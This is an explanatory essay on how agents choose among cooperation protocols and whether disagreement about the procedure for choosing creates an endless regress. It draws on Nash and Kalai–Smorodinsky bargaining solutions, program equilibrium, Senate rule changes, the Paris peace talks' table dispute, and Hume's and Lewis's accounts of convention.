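# Bargaining over which cooperation protocol to adopt, and the regress of meta-protocols

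## Several ways to cooperate, and why agents disagree about them

Agents who would all gain from cooperating can often do so in several ways, which differ in who gains most. Two companies may both want a common technical standard, but each may prefer the candidate on which it holds patents. The European Union and a country that hopes to join it may both prefer accession at any tariff to no accession, but disagree about the tariff. A cooperation protocol is a rule that tells each agent what to do in a joint situation, and so fixes how they divide the gains. A meta-protocol is a procedure for choosing among such rules. Agents who disagree about the protocol can try to negotiate one, but the negotiation needs a procedure too, and they may disagree about that. The regress of meta-protocols is the threat that every procedure for choosing a protocol needs an earlier agreed procedure. Game theorists,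 philosophers, AI researchers and voting theorists have proposed ways of ending the regress, nearly all of which draw on the same few ideas from game theory.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are numbers that represent the player's preferences, and a player values a gamble at its average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one player and no worse for any other.

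Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Nash remarked at the end of the paper that this need not hold in general. Agents can therefore disagree about which protocol to adopt, because they may prefer different equilibria.

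The standard illustration is the battle of the sexes. Two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Both want to match, but agent 1 prefers to match on A and agent 2 on B. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both matches are Pareto-efficient equilibria. If agent 1 is sure that agent 2 will choose B, its best reply is B, which gives it 1 instead of 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent randomises, choosing its own favourite with probability 3/4. The agents then fail to match with probability 5/8, and each gets 3/4 on average, less than the 1 it would get from matching on the other's favourite.

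The difficulty remains even when agents know everything about each other's preferences. Game theorists usually assume that the game is common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than everybody knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. If every student knows this but thinks she alone knows it, the fact is only mutual knowledge. Once a student announces it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Formally, K¹(A) means that every agent knows A, and Kᵐ(A) means that every agent knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A). A is common knowledge when Kᵐ(A) holds for every m.

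Even if the payoffs in the battle of the sexes and the rationality of both agents are common knowledge in this full sense, they don't determine what either agent should choose. Each agent has reason to choose A only if it expects the other to choose A, so it needs an expectation about what the other expects, and so on. Common knowledge of which matching outcome they will play would settle the choice, but the payoffs don't provide it.

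### The bargaining problem

The battle of the sexes has just two outcomes worth having, whereas most negotiations offer a range. A bargaining problem consists of a set S of payoff pairs that the agents could reach together and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), the payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement requires the consent of both agents, while either can cause disagreement alone.

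The model goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which assumes two highly rational agents with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. Nash also assumed that S is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, because the agents can always agree to choose between two agreements by tossing a fair or biased coin. Each agent values the toss at the average of the two agreements, weighted by the odds.

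As a running example, two firms have 12 units of gain to share, and the second firm can absorb at most 6. S contains every pair of gains (x, y) for the first and second firm with x and y at least 0, y at most 6 and x + y at most 12. If the firms disagree, they get (0, 0). The Pareto-efficient outcomes form the line segment from (6, 6) to (12, 0), along which whatever one firm gains the other loses.

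A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement:

maximise (x − d₁)(y − d₂), over the pairs in S with x ≥ d₁ and y ≥ d₂.

On the efficient line, x = 12 − y, so the product is y(12 − y). This increases with y up to agent 2's cap of 6, so the Nash solution is (6, 6), with a product of 36.

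The alternative that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) put forward in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* starts from the most each agent could hope for. Write a₁ and a₂ for the highest payoff each agent can get in S while the other does no worse than its disagreement payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which gains are proportional to these maxima:

(x − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

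Here a₁ = 12 and a₂ = 6, so x/12 = y/6 and x = 2y. Together with x + y = 12 this gives (8, 4). Each agent receives two thirds of its maximum, whereas in the Nash solution agent 1 receives half of its maximum and agent 2 receives its full maximum.

### Why neither solution is the obvious one

Both solutions rest on axioms, conditions a reasonable rule should meet, and they share three. The outcome must be Pareto-efficient. If the problem is symmetric between the agents, they must receive equal payoffs. Changing the units of an agent's payoffs must not change the underlying agreement. Because of this last condition, "6 each" does not mean that the firms are equally pleased, since doubling the numbers that represent agent 1's payoffs would turn the same deal into 12 and 6. The solutions differ on a fourth axiom, and the running example shows why it matters.

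Without the cap of 6, the problem would be symmetric, and any rule that meets the shared axioms would give (6, 6). The cap removes only outcomes in which agent 2 gets more than 6, so (6, 6) is still available. Agent 2 can therefore argue that if the agents thought that split fair when they had more options, losing options they had already passed over is no reason to abandon it. Kıbrıs calls this condition contraction independence. Nash uses the same argument in general form to prove that his solution is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. He rescales the payoffs so that the point with the greatest product is (1, 1), shows that no feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, and encloses the feasible set in a larger symmetric one. Symmetry and efficiency pick (1, 1) from the larger set, and contraction independence then requires the same choice from the smaller set.

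Agent 1 can reply by supposing that the firms had begun with fewer options, those on or under the straight lines that join (0, 6) to (8, 4) and (8, 4) to (12, 0). The Nash solution of that smaller problem is (8, 4), with a product of 32. Then new opportunities expand the set to its full size. Neither agent's maximum changes, yet the Nash solution moves to (6, 6), and agent 1 loses 2 units because the firms have more options. Kalai and Smorodinsky ruled this out with an axiom that Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when the feasible set expands and the other agent's maximum stays the same. Their solution gives agent 1 its 8 both before and after the expansion.

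Both arguments are reasonable, but no rule that meets the three shared axioms can satisfy both in every problem. Other rules don't help much. The egalitarian rule, which equalises the gains themselves, gives (6, 6) here. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the gains, doesn't single out an efficient outcome, since they all add up to 12.

If agent 1 applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and claims 8, while agent 2 applies the Nash solution and claims 6, both in good faith, their claims add up to 14, but there are only 12 units. The outcome then depends on the rules for conflicting claims. The simplest rules are a version of the demand game that Nash proposed in 1953, though in his own version incompatible demands still had some chance of success. Each player names a payoff at the same time. If the pair is feasible, both get what they named. Otherwise they get their disagreement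 payoffs, so here both agents end with 0.

Either agent could have avoided this by asking for less. Agent 1 would have got 6 by asking for 6, and agent 2 would have got 4 by asking for 4. The demands of 8 and 6 are therefore not an equilibrium. But (8, 4), (6, 6) and every other split on the efficient line are equilibria, because an agent that asks for more gets nothing and one that asks for less gets less. The loss can occur even if neither agent is greedy, because it is enough for each to assume that its own rule is the one in force.

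### Programs that read each other

Agents may still face this problem even if they can inspect each other's reasoning. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a simple version of that case, called a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the text of the other player's program before choosing a strategy. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

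His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two users decide whether to open their disk space to each other. Suppose each gets 2 if both share and 1 if neither does, and if only one shares, that user gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each user does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both withhold. Now suppose both submit this program: if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise withhold. The texts match, so both share and get 2. If one user submits a different program, the other's program withholds, and the user who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

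The program is brittle, since a stray space in one copy would lead to defection, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. Later designs replace the comparison of texts with proofs about what the other program will do, using Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. For choosing a protocol, though, the method supports too many outcomes. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs the players' strategies can produce are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as everyone gets at least their threat value. In the battle of the sexes, each agent's threat value is 3/4, so (3, 1), (1, 3) and the wasteful (1, 1) that results when each agent tosses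 its own coin all qualify.

In the running example, played as a demand game in whole numbers, agent 1 can submit a program that demands 8 as agent 1 or 4 as agent 2 if the other program is identical to it, and demands 12 otherwise. If both agents submit this program, they get 8 and 4. Neither gains by switching, because the other's program would then demand 12 and leave the switching agent with 0 whatever it demanded. The same program with 6 and 6 in place of 8 and 4 gives another equilibrium. But agents who want different protocols may submit different programs. If agent 1 submits the 8-and-4 program and agent 2 the 6-and-6 program, both programs demand 12 and both agents get 0, even though each program can read the other in full.

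The programs can read each other only after the players have submitted them, so each player has to guess beforehand what the other will submit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) models each player as submitting the program that is best given its beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong. Allowing flexible programs does not solve the problem. Suppose each player thinks it likely that the other's program will give in to one that always demands its own preferred outcome. Each player's best reply is then to submit a program that always makes that demand, and the two programs fail to agree. In the paper's Scheduling Game, this happens to two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting.

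### Disputes over outcomes, protocols and procedures

When agents disagree about how to cooperate, they may be disputing the outcome of the current problem, where agent 1 wants 8 and agent 2 wants 6, or they may be disputing the protocol, a rule that will also apply to other problems.

A firm can prefer the outcome a rule gives today without preferring the rule itself. Suppose the firms also expect to face the mirror image of the running example, in which agent 1's payoff cannot exceed 6. The Nash solution is again (6, 6), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is now (4, 8). If the two problems come up equally often, each firm averages 6 under either rule, so a firm that cares only about its average has no reason to prefer one rule, even if it would like 8 today. If the original problem comes up more often, agent 1 does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky and agent 2 under Nash, so they disagree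 about which rule to adopt.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, treat the dispute over the protocol as the central obstacle when different companies train AI systems separately and the systems then meet. They represent each company's idea of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by everyone's payoffs. They call it normative disagreement when the systems have learned to maximise incompatible welfare functions. Appeals to fairness can still rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial welfare function prefers payoffs of (1, 11) to (15, 10), although both outcomes are Pareto-efficient. Symmetric problems are easier still, because a fair coin that both agents can see gives an outcome that every impartial function recommends. But in asymmetric problems, the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions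 can each favour a different outcome, and each function is based on a principle.

The remaining dispute is over the procedure for choosing the protocol. Stastny and colleagues' framework allows for this dispute through higher-order norms, which are norms for resolving disagreements about norms. In the running example, the result is (8, 4) if agent 1 names the solution and (6, 6) if agent 2 does. A fair coin between the two solutions gives (7, 5) on average. Agent 1 would most like to choose the solution itself, followed by the coin and then agent 2's choice. Agent 2 ranks the procedures in the opposite order, so the firms disagree as much about how to choose a rule as they did about the split.

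## The regress argument, premise by premise

The two firms of the running example disagree about the split, about the solution that should determine it and about who should choose the solution. They could look for a procedure for choosing among procedures, but they have no obvious reason to agree on that either. The regress argument turns this worry into a claim that agents in their position can never cooperate. It needs four premises:

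1. Agents who could cooperate in several ways get the gains only if they follow the same protocol.
2. If they disagree about which protocol to follow, they will follow the same one only if some procedure settles the disagreement.
3. A procedure settles a disagreement only if the agents have already accepted it.
4. Agents who disagree about the protocol also disagree about which procedure to accept, about how to choose that procedure, and so on at every level.

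Suppose the firms disagree about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. By premises 2 and 3, they need a procedure that both have already accepted. By premise 4, they disagree about that too, so they need another accepted procedure to settle it, another to settle that, and so on without end. Each agreement has to wait for the next, so the firms never get to share the 12 units.

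People do adopt protocols, so whenever they succeed after disagreeing, at least one premise is false. The proposed remedies differ in the premise they deny:

| Premise | Remedies that deny it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents need the same protocol | Fallbacks, programs that agree by proof, programs that renegotiate | Agents whose protocols differ can still get some or all of the gains |
| Some procedure has to settle the disagreement | Conventions | Habit or a conspicuous option can bring agents to the same protocol without any procedure |
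| Agents must already have accepted the procedure | Talk, moving first, bandwagons of early adopters | An announcement or a commitment can make going along an agent's best reply, even if it never accepted being led |
| Agents disagree about procedures at every level | Lotteries, mechanisms for choosing among bargaining solutions, self-selecting rules | Agents may be closer together on procedures than on outcomes, and some rules choose themselves |

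The argument proves little without premise 4, which is easy to overlook. If the firms disagree about the split but both accept the same arbitrator, the regress ends after one step.

### Time, knowledge and stakes

A regress blocks a result only if each step depends on the next, so that agents can settle nothing at one level until they have settled something at the level above. Some endless series are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever, but the first truth doesn't depend on the later ones. The argument about protocols combines regresses in time, knowledge and stakes, which don't all block cooperation under the same conditions.

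The regress in time arises because each agreement needs an earlier one, but any group of agents has a first agreement. If agents could share a procedure only by agreeing to it, they could never start. The regress is harmless if they already share something they never agreed on, which is roughly how the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis answered it. Legislatures also start this way. The US House of Representatives begins each Congress without rules of its own. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) describes how the House works under general parliamentary law, in which a simple majority decides, until it adopts its rules. The new members never chose that law, but they can use it to choose their own rules.

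The regress in knowledge is about what the agents expect of each other. Even if both firms privately accept the Nash solution, firm 1 will hold back to 6 only if it expects firm 2 to accept it too, and firm 2 has to expect that firm 1 expects this. Common knowledge contains infinitely many such levels, so the firms would never finish if each level needed its own message. But one public announcement creates all the levels at once, like the student's announcement that the instructor will be late. The regress becomes an obstacle when agents have only private messages that may not arrive, because every confirmation then needs its own confirmation.

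In the regress of stakes, the original conflict reappears one level up. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is worth 8 to firm 1 and 4 to firm 2, and so is any procedure that leads to it, including a procedure for choosing procedures. The Nash solution, like any procedure that leads to it, is worth 6 to each firm. Each firm has 2 units at stake at every level, so moving up a level gives neither firm a new reason to concede.

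The regress would end by itself if the stakes shrank fast enough. Suppose a firm expects to lose 2 by giving way at the first level and half as much at each further level, and that it loses 0.2 in each round of arguing. The stakes at the first five levels are then 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At the fifth level the firm would rather give way than argue, and the choice made there would settle all the levels below. The force of the regress argument therefore depends on whether conflicts over procedures stay as large as conflicts over outcomes.

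### Riker's claim that institutions inherit conflicts

Political scientists encountered this question while studying votes. Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) discusses theorems from the late 1970s which show that majority rule almost always allows such cycles unless voters' preferences are restricted.

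Rules can stop the cycling. If voters compare two options first and then compare the winner with the third, and everyone votes for the option they prefer each time, the option held back until last always wins. For example, A beats B and then loses to C. Shepsle used the term "structure-induced equilibrium" for an outcome that is stable because of the rules. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* gives other examples of such rules, including committees that can veto bills in their area and a Speaker who controls the agenda.

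But the voters can work out where each agenda leads. The voter who most wants A prefers the agenda that holds A back until last, and the others reason in the same way. The voters therefore rank the three agendas just as they rank the three options, and the majority cycle carries over. If the voters look ahead and vote strategically, each agenda has a different winner from before, but the three agendas still have three different winners, so the cycle remains. In general, choosing a protocol amounts to choosing an outcome when everyone foresees the outcome of each protocol.

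The political scientist William Riker made this a general claim about institutions, which he called "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants" in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). Rules hold some people's preferences in place for a while, but the people who lose under them have a reason to change them. As Fiorina and Shepsle report Riker's view, losers in politics have strong incentives to upset the outcome because they may lose property, freedom or even their lives. Fiorina and Shepsle list several ways to do this, including adding new options, changing the rules of choice and moving the decision to another body.

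Shepsle accepts part of this. He writes that agents who choose among institutions must first work out what would happen under each and then reason backwards. But he replies that rules can themselves be in equilibrium. An equilibrium institution is a set of rules that nobody who could change them wants to change. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, illustrates this with children playing baseball beside a creek. They usually let a runner advance one extra base when the ball rolls into the water. One day the child who owns the bat and ball may insist that it counts as a home run, and the others may go along because they want a game. The children need no earlier agreement about how to make rules.

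This answers the regress in time, but it doesn't show which protocol the firms should adopt. Every efficient split is an equilibrium of the demand game, so either solution would last if both firms expected it. The other children accept the child's rule because they need his bat. In the running example neither firm has that advantage, since each gets 0 if the other walks away.

A group that can overturn its own rules can end a regress early. The US Senate's rules continue from one Congress to the next, and in 1975 they required two thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a change to the rules. That year Senator James Pearson moved to take up a proposal for an easier threshold and to close debate on his motion at once, by a procedure set out in the motion itself. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected that the existing rules forbade this. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who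 was presiding, said he would follow Pearson's procedure if the senators set the objection aside. Senator James Allen asked how the Senate could follow the procedure in a motion it had not yet adopted.

Allen's question summed up the regress argument, but the majority backed Rockefeller anyway. The senators then compromised, lowering the threshold for ordinary business to three fifths of all senators but keeping two thirds for changing the rules. In Shepsle's account, rules constrain a self-governing group unless a decisive coalition decides otherwise. The two firms can't copy this solution, because neither can decide anything without the other.

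### Choosing rules before knowing one's role

Riker's argument assumes that agents can foresee who will gain from each rule. When they can't, they may disagree less about which rule to adopt. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in 1962. According to Econlib's page on their book, *The Calculus of Consent*, people in the theory choose a constitution without being able to predict how it will affect their own welfare, a condition economists call the veil of uncertainty. *Constitutional Uncertainties* points out that people want a high threshold for passing proposals they dislike and a low one for proposals they like. A person who has to choose one threshold for a long series of unknown proposals therefore has reasons to want it high and reasons to want it low.

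The running example shows how much the veil helps. Suppose the firms choose a solution before they know which of them will be agent 1, and let p be one firm's chance of getting that role. The Nash solution gives the firm 6 in either role. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it, on average,

8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p.

If p is 1/2, this is also 6, and the firms have nothing to dispute. If p is 3/4, the firm expects 7 and the other firm expects 5, instead of 6 each. They disagree again, but each has only 1 unit at stake instead of 2. The stake falls steadily as the odds become more even, and disappears only when they are exactly even.

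These payoffs already allow for attitudes to risk. If the numbers were sums of money and both firms disliked risk, both would prefer the Nash solution's sure 6 to an even chance of 8 or 4, so they would agree on a protocol.

But the uncertainty has to be real, because a firm that already knows it is agent 1 would lose 2 units by agreeing to choose as if it didn't know. An offer to go behind the veil is itself a meta-protocol, and the firm that gains from the current roles has a reason to refuse it. Buchanan and Tullock gave unanimous consent special standing, arguing in the chapter that Econlib publishes as *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational individual would always support requiring it if reaching decisions cost almost nothing. Unanimity protects each firm from a protocol it rejects, but it can't settle their dispute, because either firm in a bargaining problem can already block any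 agreement.

Uncertainty can also keep an old rule in place. Suppose a change would give one senator 5. Of the other two, one would gain 1 and the other would lose 3, but neither knows which they will be. Each expects to lose 1, so both vote against the change, although two of the three senators would gain and the total gains exceed the loss. Shepsle uses this kind of reasoning to help explain why so many attempts to change the Senate's debate rule failed between 1917 and 1975. The firms in the running example start with no protocol and get 0 without one, so this bias towards the existing rule matters less for them.

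### The table at the Paris peace talks

Each party to the Vietnam peace talks in Paris knew how every proposal would affect its standing, so none was behind a veil of ignorance. The talks opened in May 1968, and that autumn the United States and North Vietnam agreed to include South Vietnam and the National Liberation Front (NLF), the communist-led movement fighting the government in Saigon. They avoided the question of who was legitimate by calling the two camps "our side" and "your side". The parties then spent ten weeks, from November 1968 to mid-January 1969, on the shape, number and position of the tables, according to Defence-in-Depth's *Stuck in Endless Preliminaries* (2017).

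The Americans wanted a rectangular table with two delegations on each long side. The North Vietnamese wanted a square one with a delegation on each side, according to a 6 December newspaper report that Chinmaya IAS reprints as *Geometrical deadlock in Paris*. A square would have made the NLF a separate party equal to the others. Saigon's vice president, Nguyen Cao Ky, refused any permanent seating plan that gave it that status, and North Vietnam and the NLF refused any that recognised Saigon as South Vietnam's legitimate government, according to *This Day In History*. The dispute about procedure repeated the dispute about who was entitled to govern, much as Riker would have expected.

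In mid-December Colonel Ha Van Lau of North Vietnam suggested a round table with a hole in the middle, with each side arranging its own seats. The American negotiator Cyrus Vance proposed splitting the ring to make room for two small tables in the centre. NZPA-Reuter's *Shape Of Table* reported that the talks stuck on whether to split it. On 4 January Vance and Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, cabled Washington that a continuous, unmarked round table would give them a good chance of winning agreement on drawing lots and speaking by sides, according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. On 9 January a Soviet diplomat promised to propose the unmarked table to the North Vietnamese, and by 13 January another was suggesting how far the two separate tables should stand from it, according to the notes to Read's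 *Situation Report by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. The parties agreed on 16 January to a circular table without nameplates, flags or markings, with a smaller table on either side of it.

The parties didn't need a higher procedure for choosing tables, because the Americans and the North Vietnamese already had a working channel. A member of the American delegation recalled, in an account published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, that they settled the shape in secret meetings. The unmarked circular table also let Hanoi count four delegations and Washington count two sides.

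It is less clear how much of the delay the table caused. An American participant told The Foreign Service Journal (2014) that the negotiators had known from the start that the table would be round. He blamed the delay on Saigon, which had held out in the hope of better terms from Richard Nixon, and on the wait for Nixon's inauguration. The newspaper report of 6 December supports his claim about the table, since it had already suggested a round one as a compromise. If he was right, the dispute over procedure was partly a way for Saigon to stall, because it expected to gain from delay.

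The firms in the running example can't use the Paris solution. Each delegation there could read its own meaning into an unmarked table, but vague wording can't give one firm 8 of the 12 units and the other firm 6.

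## Hume, Quine and Lewis on coordination without prior agreement

The regress argument assumes that agents who disagree about a protocol need a procedure to settle the disagreement, and that they must accept the procedure first. In the 1740s David Hume described how people come to share practices they never agreed to adopt, and in 1969 David Lewis turned this idea into a definition of convention. Both were replying to arguments that seemed to require prior agreement. Hume's opponents traced government to a contract, and Lewis faced the objection that language can't rest on convention because people couldn't have discussed the convention before they had language.

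### Why promises cannot come first

If cooperation starts with an agreement, something has to make people keep agreements. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume considered whether a person who promises creates an obligation by an act of mind, and he rejected each candidate for that act. A resolution to do something doesn't bind anyone by itself. A desire to do it isn't necessary, since people promise things they dread. Willing the action won't do either, because the will controls only present actions and a promise concerns the future. The person would therefore have to will the obligation itself. But the obligation is supposed to exist only because of that act of will, so the act would have to aim at something that depends on it, and Hume thought this made the explanation endlessly circular.

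His own explanation starts with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but the second farmer won't work today because he doesn't trust the first to help him tomorrow, and both lose their harvests. People solve this problem by inventing promises. They adopt a form of words, and anyone who uses it and then breaks their word loses everyone's trust. A farmer who says "I promise" then has a new reason to turn up tomorrow.

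A promise therefore works only among people who already share the practice of promising, and they can't have started the practice by promising to keep their promises. Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, called such a practice a convention. He meant a sense of common interest that people show one another, and that leads each to act on the expectation that the others will do the same. Two men rowing a boat pull together although neither has promised anything. In the same way, people come to leave each other's possessions alone. The rule takes hold slowly, as they repeatedly find out what happens when they break it and grow confident that others will keep it. Hume thought that languages and money began the same way.

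This ends the regress in time. But the rowers have almost nothing to dispute, since one rhythm is about as good as another, whereas the two firms in the running example have 2 units in dispute.

### Obedience without a contract

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, used similar reasoning against the theory that people must obey a government because they agreed to. Someone who holds this theory has to explain why people must keep agreements. Hume thought the only good answer was that commerce would have no security if they didn't. But society also couldn't last without laws and judges, so the same reason supports obedience directly. Basing the duty to obey on the duty to keep promises adds a step to the argument but no support, so "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other".

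Hume argued that staying in a country counts as tacit consent to its government only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. He compared a poor labourer who knows no foreign language to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the ocean. Similarly, a firm that takes 4 because it would otherwise get 0 has not thereby accepted the protocol that gave it 4.

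Hume conceded to the contract theorists that the first governments must have had some kind of consent, because people are roughly equal in strength and no chief could have ruled a crowd by force alone. In the *Treatise*, he had even granted that people would naturally set up their first government by promising to obey it, which fits his view that promising is older than government. The later essay describes a looser consent, in which a chief gave particular orders on particular occasions, people found it useful to follow them, and obeying became a habit.

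This explains why people want some government, but not which one, and Hume admitted that the second question was often the hardest. The Roman emperor Tiberius had a son, Drusus, and an older adopted son, Germanicus. Hume asked which of them should have succeeded if Tiberius had died without naming an heir. Drusus had the better claim by blood and Germanicus by age, so the choice of rule decides the heir, much as the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions decides which firm does better. In doubtful cases Hume gave considerable weight to whoever already held power, because changing governments causes disorder. If the firms already shared their gains by one solution, his argument would be a reason to keep it, but it doesn't help firms that have never cooperated to choose one.

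### Quine's regress

People also need words to make an agreement. Bertrand Russell remarked in 1921 that we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. In "Truth by Convention", W. V. Quine raised a related difficulty for the view, held by many philosophers in the 1930s, that logical truths hold by convention, as definitions do. He argued that people would need logic to apply the conventions.

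There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't adopt them one at a time. They would have to adopt general conventions, for example that whenever "if p then q" and p are both true, q is to count as true. Suppose they accept the statements "if it rains, the road gets wet" and "it is raining". To apply the convention, they have to reason that if both statements are true, then "the road gets wet" is true, that both are true, and that "the road gets wet" is therefore true. This is the pattern of inference that the convention was meant to establish. If they adopted a second convention to permit that step, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on.

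*Quine's Master Argument* (Fox 2010) separates two difficulties here. People must already understand words such as "if" and "every" to state the conventions, and they must already be able to reason with those words to draw conclusions from the conventions. Written protocols can run into both difficulties. Suppose the firms sign an agreement to use whichever solution is fairer. They need to mean the same thing by "fairer" and reach the same conclusion about the running example. They could add a clause on how to interpret the agreement, but that clause would need interpreting too.

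Quine considered whether people might adopt conventions through their behavior and put them into words only later, much as people speak before anyone writes a grammar. He granted that this fits what people do, but doubted that it explained much, because following an unstated convention is hard to tell apart from merely behaving regularly. Answering this doubt required explaining, without appealing to agreement, what makes a regularity a convention.

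### Lewis's definition

Lewis tried to do this in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people gain from fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Two friends who want to have dinner together, and who like two restaurants equally, have a problem of this kind. A regularity R in people's behaviour is a convention in a recurring situation if five conditions hold and are common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces them, and they amount to the following, with driving on the right as the example:

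1. Everyone conforms to R. They all drive on the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all want to avoid collisions and care little about which side they use.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do. If all the other drivers keep right, they want the last one to keep right, and so does that driver.
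5. There is another possible regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one did. Driving on the left would have worked as well.

The fourth condition requires that nobody wants anyone to deviate. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which a player might still want somebody else to act differently. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, meaning that something else could have done the same job. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions, so one driver on the wrong side of the road doesn't end the convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view among philosophers.

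People can coordinate through expectations instead of an agreement. A driver keeps right because she expects others to, and every journey gives her more evidence that they will. Nobody has to have accepted a procedure for choosing the side. Lewis's definition also answers Quine's doubt, because it distinguishes a convention from a mere regularity. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because people would do both whatever they expected of others.

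### Precedent and what it leaves open

Reasoning alone doesn't tell the two friends which restaurant to choose. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium, each friend chooses at random, so they miss each other half the time. Lewis relied instead on salience, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. An option is salient if it stands out from the others. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. In Lewis's account, people first reach a solution by chance, by agreement or because it is salient. Precedent then makes it more salient, until everyone expects it.

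Critics asked why salience should give anyone a reason to act. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert pointed out that noticing a conspicuous option doesn't tell me that you will choose it, and her fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how it becomes common knowledge that people will choose the salient option. Precedent seems to answer both, since past behaviour is evidence of future behaviour, but the economist Robert Sugden argued that people can extend the same past behaviour in different ways, so they also have to agree about which pattern to continue.

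In the running example, suppose the firms have divided 12 units many times, always equally and always without the cap on firm 2's payoff. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give equal division in those problems, so the firms' history fits both. When the cap first appears, firm 2 expects (6, 6) if it thinks they have been following the Nash solution, while firm 1 expects (8, 4) if it thinks they have been following the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

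Sugden concluded that learning from experience can't replace salience, because people need shared standards about which patterns to project into the future. These standards would have to come from psychology or upbringing, since agreeing on them would raise the same problem. This ends the regress for people who find the same things natural, but may not for agents with very different backgrounds, or for firms that each find it natural to read things in their own favour.

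### Conventions between people who want different things

The battle of the sexes tests Lewis's definition, because both agents want to match but prefer different matches. Always matching on A meets the fourth condition, because if one agent chooses A, both want the other to choose it too. It meets the fifth because the same holds for B. The third is doubtful. Agent 2 gets 3 from matching on B, 1 from matching on A and 0 from failing to match, so its preference for B over A is twice as strong as its preference for A over no match. Lewis allowed that a practice can meet his conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and on that view always choosing A is a weak convention. The running example fits his definition less well, because the firms' preferences are directly opposed everywhere on the efficient line.

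These practices can last even if they fall outside the definition. For example, every efficient split is an equilibrium of the demand game. The third condition concerns how much people quarrel about a convention, but expectations can sustain a practice even when people quarrel about it.

Jean Hampton applied this to politics in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). Thomas Hobbes had argued that people escape a state of war by agreeing to obey a sovereign, but it is unclear who could enforce such an agreement before there was a sovereign. Hampton treated the choice of sovereign as a battle of the sexes with many players, in which everyone prefers any sovereign to war but people have different favourites. Once most people obey one candidate, the rest do better by joining them, so no earlier authority is needed to enforce a contract. People still have to converge on one candidate,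 though, and Hume described what can happen when they don't. The conspirators who murdered the emperor Commodus chose Pertinax to succeed him. The Roman guards accepted him unwillingly, soon murdered him and sold the empire to Julian. Commanders in Syria and Britain made their own claims, and Severus won by war.

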